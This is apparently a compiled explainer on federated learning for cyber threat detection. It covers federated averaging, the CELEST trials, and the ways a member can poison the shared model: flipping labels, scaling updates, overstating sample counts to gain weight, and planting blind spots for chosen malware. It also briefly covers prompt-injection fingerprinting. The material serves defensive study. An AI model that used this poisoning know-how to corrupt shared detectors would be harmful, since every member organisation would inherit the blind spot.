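# Checking the models that members contribute to a federated threat-intelligence network

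## What is a federated threat-intelligence network, and what do its members send?

A federated threat-intelligence network is a group of organisations that jointly train a model to detect cyberattacks without sharing their security logs. Each member trains a copy of the model on its own logs and sends that copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one model and returns it to every member. The idea grew out of the ordinary exchange of cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attacks, attackers and their tools that helps others detect or prevent attacks. The merged model is only as trustworthy as the copies that go into it, but no one else can see the logs a member used to train its copy.

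### Indicators of compromise and their limits

Organizations mostly share threat intelligence as indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a malicious domain, an IP address or the hash of a file (a short code that identifies the file). A bank that finds malware contacting a domain passes the domain on, and other banks block it or search their own logs for it. The usual channels are MISP, a sharing platform, and two paired standards: STIX, a language for describing threats, and TAXII, a protocol for sending the descriptions.

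Published indicators quickly lose their value because attackers move to new servers and domains. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) puts the useful life of an IP address as an indicator at hours to a few days. It can be even shorter. In an attack that Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022) staged in *CELEST*, the malware's control server changed its address every 30 minutes.

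Raw logs contain more information that stays useful, because they show how malware behaves as well as where it connects. But few organisations can share them, because a web log records which sites employees visited and sometimes includes what they typed there, stored in the URLs. The EU's data protection law (GDPR) and cybersecurity directive (NIS-2) restrict sharing further. Even for research, Ongun and colleagues used logs with masked internal addresses and URL parameters, and kept all the analysis on university servers.

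Members can instead send a trained model, which captures general patterns of malicious traffic. These patterns stay useful longer than any single address, and members don't have to share their logs.

### One round of federated learning

The technique behind such a network is federated learning. The members agree on the design of the model and then repeat the same round many times:

1. The aggregator, the server that does the merging, sends the current global model to every member.
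2. Each member continues to train that model on its own labelled logs, in which every entry carries a mark as malicious or benign. The result is its local model.
3. Each member sends back an update: the weights of its local model (the numbers that training adjusts), or the change in those weights since the last global model. It also reports how many examples it trained on.
4. The aggregator merges the updates into a new global model, and the next round starts from there.

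The standard merging rule is federated averaging. It takes a mean of the local models in which each member counts in proportion to its training examples:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, W_i^t$$

Here $G_t$ is the global model after round $t$, $W_i^t$ is the local model of member $i$, $|D_i|$ is the number of examples that member $i$ used in the round, and $|D|$ is the total over all $n$ members.

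Suppose a bank trains on 60,000 log entries, a hospital on 30,000 and a small university on 10,000, so their shares of the data are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One weight of the model is 0.30 before the round, and training changes it to 0.20 at the bank, 0.50 at the hospital and 1.00 at the university. The new global value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.37. If the members send changes instead, the aggregator averages −0.10, +0.20 and +0.70 with the same shares and adds the result, +0.07, to 0.30, which again gives 0.37.

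An unweighted mean would have given 0.57. The university changed the weight the most, perhaps because only it had seen a new kind of malware, but it has a tenth of the data, so its value counts for a tenth of the average. The aggregator also has to accept the university's figure of 10,000 without checking it, because it has no logs to count.

A real update contains too many such weights for an analyst to read them like a list of domains. The detector in CELEST, for example, passes 5,862 features of a web request through a single hidden layer of 128 units, which comes to about 750,000 weights.

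### Why a security network differs from a network of phones

Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning in 2017 with mobile phones in mind. A phone network can have millions of members, and the server selects only a fraction of them in each round, so one unusual phone has little effect on the average. A security network has a handful of members or a few dozen, all of them organisations, and all take part in every round. Researchers call this arrangement cross-silo federated learning. With so few members, a single contribution has a large effect on the average. However, Ongun and colleagues point out that an organisation has the resources to take an active part in defending the network, which a phone or a smart device does not.

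Reliable labels are scarce because someone has to judge whether a log entry is malicious, most entries are never judged, and a new attack may not resemble anything an analyst has seen before. Malicious entries are also rare. Botnets (groups of hijacked machines) account for 2.2 per cent of the traffic in CTU-13, a public collection that Röder and colleagues used, so a model that labelled everything benign would be right almost 98 per cent of the time but catch nothing. Researchers therefore prefer measures built on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attacks that set off an alarm. One such measure is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, which ranges from 0 to 1.

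Members also see different attacks. A hospital may face ransomware in a month when a university faces a botnet, and their benign traffic differs too. Data whose distribution differs between members in this way are uneven ("non-IID" or "heterogeneous" in the literature).

Röder and colleagues measured how strongly this marks the updates. They divided CTU-13, which contains 13 botnet campaigns from one university network, among ten simulated members, so that each saw only part of each of three to five campaigns. After each round, the aggregator grouped updates that pointed in similar directions. With plain federated averaging, these groups matched the true campaigns almost perfectly in the best round. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, peaked at 0.97 and averaged 0.80 over the first seven rounds. On UNSW-NB15, a second dataset with more varied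 attacks, the peak was 0.58 and varied widely between runs. They also trained members to encode their indicators in the updates, hoping to strengthen the effect, but found no improvement that they could distinguish from chance or from the effect of simpler training.

The CTU-13 result shows that honest members can send updates that point in quite different directions merely because different attackers target them. It also shows that the aggregator can learn from the updates which organisations face the same attacker, without seeing any log entries. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, would prevent this, but it would also make the grouping impossible. The detector was weak in these trials, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here averaged over the classes) of about 0.5, partly because the researchers chose settings that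 favoured the grouping over detection.

### CELEST, a worked case from 2022

CELEST, from Northeastern University and the University of Virginia, ran on live networks as well as on stored data. It used HTTP logs, the records of unencrypted web requests, from the borders of two university networks. The logs averaged 20 million and 9 million entries a day. Removing popular domains, which seldom serve malware, left between 1,900 and 31,000 entries for each half-hour round.

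Besides the detector, the members share a numerical representation of URLs, which they build first. It gives similar URLs similar numbers. To build it, the server sends a text model to each member in turn, and each member trains it further on its own URLs before sending it back. In a test on malicious URLs, this representation did as well as one built from pooled data, with a PR-AUC of 0.88 for both.

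The main experiment tested whether one network could detect malware that had appeared only on the other. Ongun and colleagues merged traces of three kinds of malware into the real university logs. Two were Mirai and Gafgyt, which infect internet-connected devices, and the third was a mixed collection of programs that steal data. Each university trained on one kind. The results at the first university, in PR-AUC, were as follows.

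| First university trained on | Second university trained on | Tested at the first on | Local model | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Gafgyt | Gafgyt | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mirai | Data theft | Data theft | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Gafgyt | Mirai | Mirai | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gafgyt | Data theft | Data theft | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Data theft | Mirai | Mirai | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Data theft | Gafgyt | Gafgyt | 0.60 | 0.80 |

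When the families are similar, as Mirai and Gafgyt are, the local model does nearly as well as the global one, but when they differ, the global model does much better. The local model of a university that had trained only on Mirai scored 0.26 on the data thieves, while the global model, which had learned about them from the other university, scored 0.75. That is good transfer, but the global model is not yet usable as an alarm, because at the setting that catches 90 per cent of the data thieves it also flags 1 per cent of benign entries. At these volumes, that would mean some 20 to 300 false alarms every half-hour.

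Adding members helped detect some attacks more than others. To test more than two members, the researchers split the university networks into as many as 30 artificial members, though all the traffic still came from two institutions. Going from four members to 30 raised the score for data theft at the first university from 0.71 to 0.81, but the score for Mirai barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95.

Federated learning cannot spread knowledge that no member has, so CELEST also uses active learning, in which the system selects the entries that are most useful for an analyst to check. Half are the entries that the global model finds most suspicious, and half are the most unusual compared with the member's recent traffic. When no member had any labels for the three malware families, the global model scored 0.19 on Mirai at the first university. The score rose to 0.70 with 100 entries checked in every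 half-hour round and 0.87 with 500, compared with 0.97 with full labels. Checking 500 entries every half-hour is a lot of work for human analysts, and the method assumes that they always judge correctly.

In the live trial, the two universities trained a global model over ten days in June 2021 while the researchers let a tamed version of Mirai spread among 282 machines set up for the trial. Only the first university labelled the attack traffic. The second had no labelled examples, so its local model scored zero. At the second university, the global model scored 0.24 after three days of training, 0.83 after six and 0.93 after ten. It recognised a similar attack perfectly in August. It scored 0.67 in October, when the malware rotated its control server's domain as well as its address.

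The trial also found malware that was not part of the staged attack. On one day in June, the researchers examined the 100 highest-ranked entries at each university. Most came from the staged attack or had already set off the commercial detection system. Another 42 were URLs, on 20 domains, that the commercial system had missed but VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files and addresses, flagged as malicious. The status of the remaining 24 was unknown, and the researchers counted them as false alarms.

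CELEST thus showed on real networks that one organisation's labels can protect another, but the evidence comes from two universities and covers a kind of traffic that encryption increasingly hides. Ongun and colleagues assumed that the aggregator is honest and that members mostly act in good faith. They also allowed for some members poisoning the model, which means corrupting it through manipulated contributions, and built a defence called DTrust.

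Most later work has stayed in the laboratory. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) describes ransomware detection on a platform from the company Sherpa.ai, where the global model performed about as well as one trained on pooled data and clearly better than models trained on a single server. Because the experiments serve to confirm that the company's own platform works, they need independent replication. In September 2026, Röder and colleagues still had to simulate network members.

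### What networks exchange in 2026

Judging by public accounts, live sharing still consists mostly of indicators and findings. A prominent new example is Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which went live on 14 July 2026 according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Faster Cyber Clock as Gold Eagle Goes Live*. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* says it collects vulnerability information from several industries, coordinates the validation of that information and helps distribute patches. This is traditional intelligence sharing, with no joint training of models.

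The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is at an earlier stage. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. Under the plan in Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organisations would report security incidents and near misses with AI systems in confidence, and SAFE might publish tests, detection rules and reference configurations in return. The plan does not include an exchange of trained models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary, unlike a breach, never becomes public (quoted in Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

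*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), from Microsoft researchers, describes a system in which services share fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which are more like threat indicators than models. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious commands in the text that a language model receives. A company may run several services on such models but be unable, for privacy reasons, to pass the prompts themselves between them. To make a fingerprint, the system removes personal details from the prompt, turns the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, keeps only the sign of each number as a bit, and flips some bits at random. In the main test, each bit had a 12% chance of being flipped, so about 92 of 768 bits changed. Other services then search their logs for fingerprints that differ in few places. In tests with simulated services and attacks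 paraphrased by GPT-4o, the method reached an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.77 for SimHash, an established fingerprinting method. The design links the services of one company, not separate organisations.

RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a 14 July commentary by the analyst Vanessa Geidel, urges Australia to build a federated model with regional partners to counter cyber incidents, disinformation and threats at sea. No country has exchanged a model under this proposal. The closest working example RAND cites is a fraud-prediction model at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings, which used federated learning and detected fraud with a reported success rate of 80 per cent. Geidel finds little cross-border use of federated learning against security threats in Asia and the Pacific.

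Three US national laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, do exchange models, and had a prototype by December 2025. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes how software passes the updated weights between the laboratories, averages them and sends the result out for the next phase of training, while the data stay where they are. But the model is a language model for the laboratories' own specialised questions, not a detector of attacks.

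*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), an update from August, gives an idea of the practical load. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter version is about 130 gigabytes, and the aggregator must hold several copies at once. The team first tested the method on public scientific papers, split three ways, to compare the federated model with one trained at a single site. Federated training of the 8-billion-parameter version took 28 hours, against 45 for the single-site run. The federated run of the largest version was still in progress. The laboratories' own data are unevenly distributed among the three, and Carlson still sees barriers to wide adoption, including failures that arise because the server and members must stay in constant contact.

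The three laboratories all belong to the same federal agency, and their executives set the terms for transferring weights in a single memorandum before any transfer began. A network of competing companies would lack this advantage.

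## What would make a contributed model genuine?

Someone who calls a member's update "authentic" or "validated" may mean that it really came from the member, that the member trained it honestly, or that it is safe to merge. The two words run together five separate claims:

1. Origin: the update comes from the member named on it.
2. Integrity: nobody altered it on the way to the aggregator.
3. Provenance: it results from the agreed training on the data the member claims to have used.
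4. Truth of the data: the logs describe real events, and their labels are correct.
5. Validity: the model helps the network and hides no harmful behaviour.

Suppose a bank reports training on 60,000 log entries. Origin means that the bank sent the update, and integrity means that the numbers received are the ones it sent. Provenance means that the bank's computers ran the agreed program on those 60,000 entries, starting from the current global model. The data are true if the entries match what happened on the bank's network and those marked malicious record actual attacks. Validity depends on how the model will perform at the other members.

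Outsiders have the most trouble checking provenance and the truth of the data, because the evidence for both stays inside the bank. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that federated learning brings its own kind of opacity to medicine, which they call federation opacity. Hospitals keep their records private, just as members of a security network keep their logs private.

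"Integrity" has a different meaning in the main reference for attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy defines an integrity violation as an attack that makes a model produce the predictions the attacker wants. In the list above, that would be a failure of validity. An update can reach the aggregator unaltered and still violate integrity in NIST's sense.

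### How the claims come apart

Suppose an intruder takes over a hospital's training server, which also holds the hospital's key for signing updates. The intruder swaps the trained model for another and lets the server sign it. The signature is valid and the file arrives unchanged, so integrity holds. Origin holds only in the sense that the update came from the hospital's systems, since nobody at the hospital chose to send it. Provenance fails, and validity probably does as well.

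The intruder may not need to touch the model. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the source code as a separate attacker capability, and cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Manipulating that randomness can make the finished model worse at recognising classes the attacker chooses. A member that installed the altered software would believe it had trained the model as agreed.

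A model's provenance can also be sound when its training data are misleading. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on home security gateways that learn from the traffic of the devices around them. According to *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), the attack adds small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data and slowly builds up a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The gateway trains correctly on traffic that really crossed its network, but it learns to treat the attacker's traffic as normal, just as it would if that traffic had been mislabelled.

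*DÏoT* (2018), an earlier system for such gateways, shows why it matters who controls the member. The gateway can filter out suspicious examples before it trains if an attacker can only send traffic past it. But if the attacker is the gateway's own user, nobody can make the gateway run that filter, so the central service that receives the updates has to defend against the attack.

Attackers have already poisoned shared threat data outside federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which someone submitted slightly varied samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. As a result, VirusTotal misclassified that family.

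Even correct labels don't guarantee a harmless model. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them, as when antivirus software labels files that anyone can submit. In BadSampler, an attack described in *FedThief* (2025), the malicious member trains on whichever of its examples the model gets most wrong, which makes the model worse on new data. The member changes neither the examples nor the labels, so each log entry is true. Whether provenance fails depends on how precisely the members agreed on the training. If the agreement doesn't say how to select examples, the member hasn't broken it.

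False labels often have innocent causes. The head of the team behind Dependabot, GitHub's tool for finding vulnerable and malicious software components, describes some in *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (Help Net Security, September 2026). A malware report may name the wrong package, or a researcher may withdraw a finding after others have imported it. If a member labelled its logs from such a feed, its model would learn the mistake, even though the update's origin, integrity and provenance were all in order. The article's remedy is to link each record to the exact change that added it, so that the team can reverse a bad import in one step. An averaged model is harder to correct, because every later round starts from weights that already contain the error.

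A copied model fails on provenance but scores about as well as the original in tests. Every member receives the global model, so a member with no data can add a little random noise to it and send it back. If a member copies another member's model, the aggregator also counts one organisation's experience twice. Help Net Security warns of the same problem with ordinary threat reports. Shared repositories often lose track of who found something first, so an organisation's own report can come back to it looking like independent confirmation.

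Conversely, an update can look like an attacker's even when all five claims are true. If a hospital is the first to encounter a new kind of ransomware, its update may differ sharply from all the others because no other member has seen the attack. The network needs this kind of update most, since the main benefit in CELEST came from malware that only one university had trained on.

An honest model can also be useless to some of its recipients. *Federated Learning as enabler for Collaborative Security between not Fully-Trusting Distributed Parties* (Lavaur, Costé and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained on industrial control systems typically cannot monitor office networks. Whether a model works on another member's network depends largely on the features it uses. An IP address inside one network may mean something else in another, or not exist there, while the time between packets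 should vary little between networks for the same class of device.

Members who care only about validity, meaning whether the detector works, still need the other four claims, because they cannot judge validity from the model alone. Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Khaddaj and others that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The hospital's new ransomware pattern and an attacker's trigger may look alike. To tell them apart, the network needs evidence from outside the model, such as who trained it and on what data, and the other four claims cover that evidence.

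### Kinds of bad contribution

*GShield* (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by method and goal. The attacker manipulates either the training data or the update, either to degrade the model generally or to make it fail on particular inputs. With a few additions, this classification also covers contributions that are not attacks on the model.

| Kind | Intent | Means | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
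| Error | None | Wrong labels, faulty sensors, software bugs | Truth of the data, or provenance if the training program has a bug |
| Free riding | To receive the global model without contributing | A fabricated update, such as a copy with added noise | Provenance |
| Data poisoning | To weaken the detector or blind it to chosen attacks | Planted log entries, false labels, invented data | Validity, and usually truth of the data |
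| Model poisoning | To weaken the detector or blind it to chosen attacks | Manipulated weights | Provenance and validity |
| Backdoor | To let through inputs that carry a secret trigger | Data poisoning or model poisoning | Validity, and any claim the chosen means breaks |
| Many false identities | To multiply one participant's influence | Invented members under one controller | Origin |

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning: the attacker marks malicious traffic as benign, or swaps one class of attack for another. Some attackers choose the swap with care. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe an attack that first works out the average features of each class and then the distance between the averages:

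$$\psi_l = \frac{1}{|D(l)|} \sum_{x \in D(l)} \Psi(x), \qquad d(l,l') = \lVert \psi_l - \psi_{l'} \rVert_2$$

Here $D(l)$ is the set of examples in class $l$, $\Psi(x)$ is the list of features of example $x$, and $d(l,l')$ is the distance between classes $l$ and $l'$. The attacker gives examples the label of the nearest other class. For instance, if data theft most resembles ordinary file uploads, the attacker labels it as uploads. An attacker without suitable data can train a generator to imitate other members' examples and then give the imitations false labels.

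A free rider does harm without meaning to, because its update dilutes the others. In the earlier example, three members with 100,000 examples between them moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.37. If a fourth member claims another 100,000 examples and returns the weight unchanged at 0.30, the average rises only to 0.335, half as far as it would have without the free rider.

False identities, known as Sybils, complicate the claim of origin. Each invented member may sign its own updates correctly without being a separate organisation, so a check of origin has to cover admission to the network as well as the updates.

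NIST's taxonomy fits deliberate attacks on the model well. It classifies an attack by whether the attacker wants to violate the system's availability, integrity or privacy, and by what the attacker controls. Control of the training data allows data poisoning, and control of the model allows model poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues find mostly in work on federated learning. They also note that a backdoor usually requires control of the inputs at the time of use, because the attacker has to add the trigger. Attackers can easily meet this requirement in threat detection, since they compose the traffic they send.

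The taxonomy fits the rest of the table less well. It expressly excludes flaws that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and neither its index of attacks nor its glossary has an entry for free riding or false identities. A free rider wants the model to keep working, so it doesn't belong among attackers who want to disrupt or misdirect the model. Surveys of federated learning cover these cases. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists two kinds of free rider, anonymous and selfish, as well as collusion through Sybils (false identities). Raj P V and colleagues include free riders among the threats to performance and allow that structural conditions, as well as malice, may cause a loss of performance.

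Another common term, "Byzantine", obscures the difference between malice and error. *FedEDAuth* (2026), a paper on detecting counterfeit chips, applies it to both malicious and faulty members, whereas *FedThief* uses it for attacks. The difference hardly matters to the mathematics of merging, because if an analyst and an attacker put the same wrong label on the same entries, training produces the same update. It matters much more to the network, which would want to expel the attacker but keep the member whose analyst made the mistake and help correct the labels.

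### Which claim each check addresses

Raj P V and colleagues sort defences by where they act: on the training data, the local updates, the global model or the server. The table below groups them by the claim they address. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which program ran inside a protected part of a computer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

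| Family of checks | What the checker examines | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of members | The organisation behind each name | Origin |
| Digital signatures | The key that signed the update, and whether the file still matches the signature | Origin, integrity |
| Attestation | The program that produced the update | Provenance |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | A proof that the update follows from the agreed training on hidden data | Provenance |
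| Cleaning of training data | The member's logs and labels before training | Truth of the data |
| Forensics after an attack | The training examples that led to a wrong prediction | Truth of the data |
| Comparison and robust aggregation | The size or direction of an update relative to the others | Validity |
| Testing on a trusted test set | Predictions on labelled examples believed to be clean | Validity |
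| Judgement by other members | Performance on those members' own data | Validity for those members |
| Inspection for backdoors | The model's internal responses and possible triggers | Validity |
| Proofs about hidden updates | A proof that an update stays within agreed limits, for example on its size | Validity |

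## How much damage can one bad contribution do?

With plain averaging, a single member can turn the global model into any model it chooses. Researchers have known this since 2017, but they still disagree about whether real attackers could exploit it. Much of the disagreement comes from studies of phone networks, where each participant is one of millions and matters far less than one organisation in a network of ten.

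### Why an average offers no protection

Suppose ten members with equal amounts of data are training one weight of the model. Nine of them send a change of 1 and the tenth sends −19. The sum is 9 − 19 = −10, so the mean is −1. The weight moves as far as the nine honest members wanted, but in the opposite direction.

The tenth member could have chosen any other result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this holds for every linear merging rule, which is any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed number and adds up the products:

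$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the update from member $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the share that the rule gives it, and $n$ is the number of members. If member $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\right)$$

This cancels what everyone else sent and replaces it with $U$. In the example, each share is 0.1 and the attacker wants $U = -1$, so it sends 10 × (−1 − 0.9) = −19.

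A member with a small share of the data can still carry out the attack by sending a more extreme number. In the earlier example of a bank, a hospital and a university, the university had a tenth of the data and the merged weight came to 0.37. The university could have made that weight zero by sending −2.70 instead of 1.00.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others are sending. A member normally sees only the merged model, so it can't steer that model to an exact result, but it can still wreck it. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) simulated attackers who multiply a harmful update by an arbitrarily large constant, such as 10<sup>20</sup>, so that it outweighs everyone else's updates.

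Such a number is easy to spot, and robust aggregation is designed to limit its effect, but a plain average includes it like any other. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the aggregator could give the bad member's contribution zero weight only if it could identify that member. The member need not be malicious, since they list stalled processes and biased data samples among the practical causes of arbitrary updates.

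Averaging remains the usual choice for merging models. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All of them offered federated averaging, but only three offered a merging rule designed to resist poisoning.

### The sample count that nobody checks

A member can also gain influence by lying about how many examples it trained on, because the aggregator can't check the figure. Shi, Wan and colleagues call this a weight attack in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021). *Federated Learning* (2021) also warns that unreliable participants may report a false dataset size.

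If nine members report 1,000 examples each and the tenth reports 91,000, the tenth member has 91 per cent of the weight, even if it trained on only 1,000 examples or none.

A false count also makes the attack harder to detect. With an equal share, the attacker had to send −19 to bring the average down to −1. With 91 per cent of the weight, it needs to send only about −1.2, because 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × (−1.2) is roughly −1. An aggregator that checked only the size of each update would be unlikely to flag it.

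The aggregator could ignore the counts and give every member an equal share, but then an organisation with very little data would have as much influence as one with a great deal. It could also reject counts that look too high, but honest members can hold vastly different amounts of data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied medical datasets that are naturally divided by institution. In a collection of skin images from six centres, one centre holds 53.4 per cent of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9 per cent. A dishonest member among the ten above could get the same 53.4 per cent share by claiming 10,300 examples.

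Malkani also simulated an attack by the largest centre. The attack reduced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under robust aggregation rules that weighted centres by sample count, and by 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that weighted every centre equally. The sample counts in this test were true, so the danger comes from concentrating weight in one centre, whether or not it gained that weight by overstating its count. The study is a preprint by a single master's student and covers medicine, so its figures are a rough guide at best for threat detection.

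### Poisoning the CELEST detector

In CELEST, Ongun and colleagues used security data to train a global model with 30 simulated members for one day, in 48 half-hour rounds. From the 20th round, some members tried to make the model overlook a particular pattern of malicious traffic.

The researchers tried plain label flipping and a more damaging version in which the malicious members also scaled up their updates before sending them. The table shows the results of the scaled attack with five malicious members and no defence.

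| Pattern the attackers wanted to hide | Malware that all members trained on | PR-AUC without poisoning | PR-AUC with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by the program CosmicDuke | Mirai | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| An attack on home routers | Data theft | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| An exploit of ThinkPHP, a toolkit for building websites | Data theft | 0.70 | 0.06 |

In the CosmicDuke case, the score fell to 0.11 within six rounds, or three hours, of the start of the attack. The team's own defence, DTrust, later brought it back to 0.93.

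Five other members in these trials had correctly labelled examples of the pattern. Ongun and colleagues call these members helpers, and also varied their number in the CosmicDuke case. A single malicious member could bring the score down to 0.11 when there was only one helper, although it took ten rounds. With five helpers, the attacker needed five malicious members to do equivalent damage.

A helper's examples push the weights towards recognising the pattern, while the attacker's false labels push them the other way. With one attacker and one helper, the other 28 members have never seen the pattern, so their training does little to counter the false labels. A large membership therefore doesn't protect a network against this attack unless enough members have examples of the pattern.

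A threat-intelligence network is useful mainly because it spreads knowledge of attacks that only one member has seen. These are also the attacks that a bad contribution can hide most easily, because only one member's contribution teaches the model to detect them. As more members encounter and label an attack, it becomes harder to erase from the model, but those members then need one another's help less.

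The five-member result is compatible with the proof that one member is always enough, because the proof assumes a stronger attacker, who knows all the other updates and can send any numbers. The attackers in CELEST trained on false labels and scaled up the resulting updates. The trial shows what this fairly simple method can achieve on real web traffic, and a more capable attacker might need fewer members.

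### A blind spot that every member inherits

A criminal group that wants to sabotage a detector would gain more by making it miss only the group's own malware than by destroying it completely. If the global model suddenly failed on everything, the members would notice and go back to an older version.

Such a gap barely changes overall scores. Suppose a member tests the global model on 100,000 log entries, of which 2,000 are malicious and 100 come from one malware family. The model catches 1,800 of the malicious entries, including 90 from that family. An attacker then makes the model miss the whole family, so it catches only 1,710. Accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points. Recall falls more noticeably, from 90 to 85.5 per cent, but a member might attribute that to a change in the traffic. If the test data contained no examples of the family, neither figure would change.

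The blind spot then spreads through the network's normal operation, because all members use the same global model. Malware that gets past it at one organisation can get past it at the others. If each organisation had trained its own detector, the attacker would have had to create the blind spot in each one separately. Members that have never encountered the malware rely on the network to recognise it, and they are the least able to notice the problem.

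A malicious member also receives the global model after every round. It can run its own malware through the model, check whether the model still flags it, and keep poisoning until it doesn't. An outsider who plants misleading traffic in a member's logs would have to guess whether the poisoning had worked.

### How realistic is the threat?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that the research literature greatly exaggerates the danger of bad contributions. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls a quarter of the participants. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

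They therefore simulated much smaller shares, with either 0.1 per cent of devices training on poisoned data or 0.01 per cent sending manipulated updates. With plain averaging and no defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell from 86.6 per cent to 85.1 per cent with poisoned data and to 82.9 per cent with manipulated updates. Earlier work had predicted a collapse in accuracy, far worse than these losses. With simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, the loss was at most about one percentage point.

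Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after testing attacks on images, text and tables under conditions closer to those of real phone networks. Several attacks that had looked reliable became erratic, or damaged the model's ordinary performance so much that they would have been easier to notice.

Both studies depend heavily on the random selection of phones, which leaves most rounds without an attacker. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a server picks a tenth of the devices at random. The chance that it picks a given device five rounds in a row is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001 per cent. In a network of organisations, every member takes part in every round, so the chance is 100 per cent.

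Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, under plain averaging, the model stops improving once the server selects even one device that sends manipulated updates. Training still works in phone networks because the server rarely selects such a device. A security network with one such member would receive manipulated updates in every round.

The share of attackers doesn't carry over either. One hostile member is 10 per cent of a network of ten organisations and 25 per cent of a network of four, so neither network can have a share as small as 0.01 per cent. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which tests a defence against backdoors, makes the same point about a simulated network of ten institutions, where the malicious members contribute a larger part of every round because there are so few members and all of them participate.

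Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that networks of organisations are hard for an attacker to get into. Banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. Manipulating updates over a long period would require an attacker to break into one of them and stay there, or a member to break its contract and risk prosecution. The researchers consider this so unlikely that they didn't test it.

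This is a reasonable argument about probability, and it applies to a security network too. A consortium of banks that know one another is much safer than a service anyone can join. But the argument doesn't cover how much damage an intruder could do after getting in. It is also weaker for threat detection than for most other uses of federated learning, because a break-in at one member could help an attacker get past the defences of all the others. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a plausible attack on such a network would need a strong incentive.

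Researchers simulated a network of 50 organisations that collected data from many users, a small percentage of whom supplied false data. Plain averaging withstood the false data, even when the researchers concentrated it in a few organisations, because the many honest organisations outweighed them. One poisoned member has 2 per cent of the weight in a network of 50 equal members but 10 per cent in a network of ten, so the honest majority provides much less protection in the smaller network.

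More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, not attacks on particular inputs, which are the greater worry in security. Their review of earlier work describes an attack by Bhagoji and others in which one malicious participant made an averaged model misclassify a chosen example every time. They also acknowledge that simple false labels can plant a backdoor even in a model with modern defences, although the same method has no effect when used to lower overall accuracy.

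Their results are therefore good evidence that a large network can tolerate a few participants who try to make the model worse in general, but little evidence that a network of ten organisations is safe from one member who wants to hide one kind of malware.

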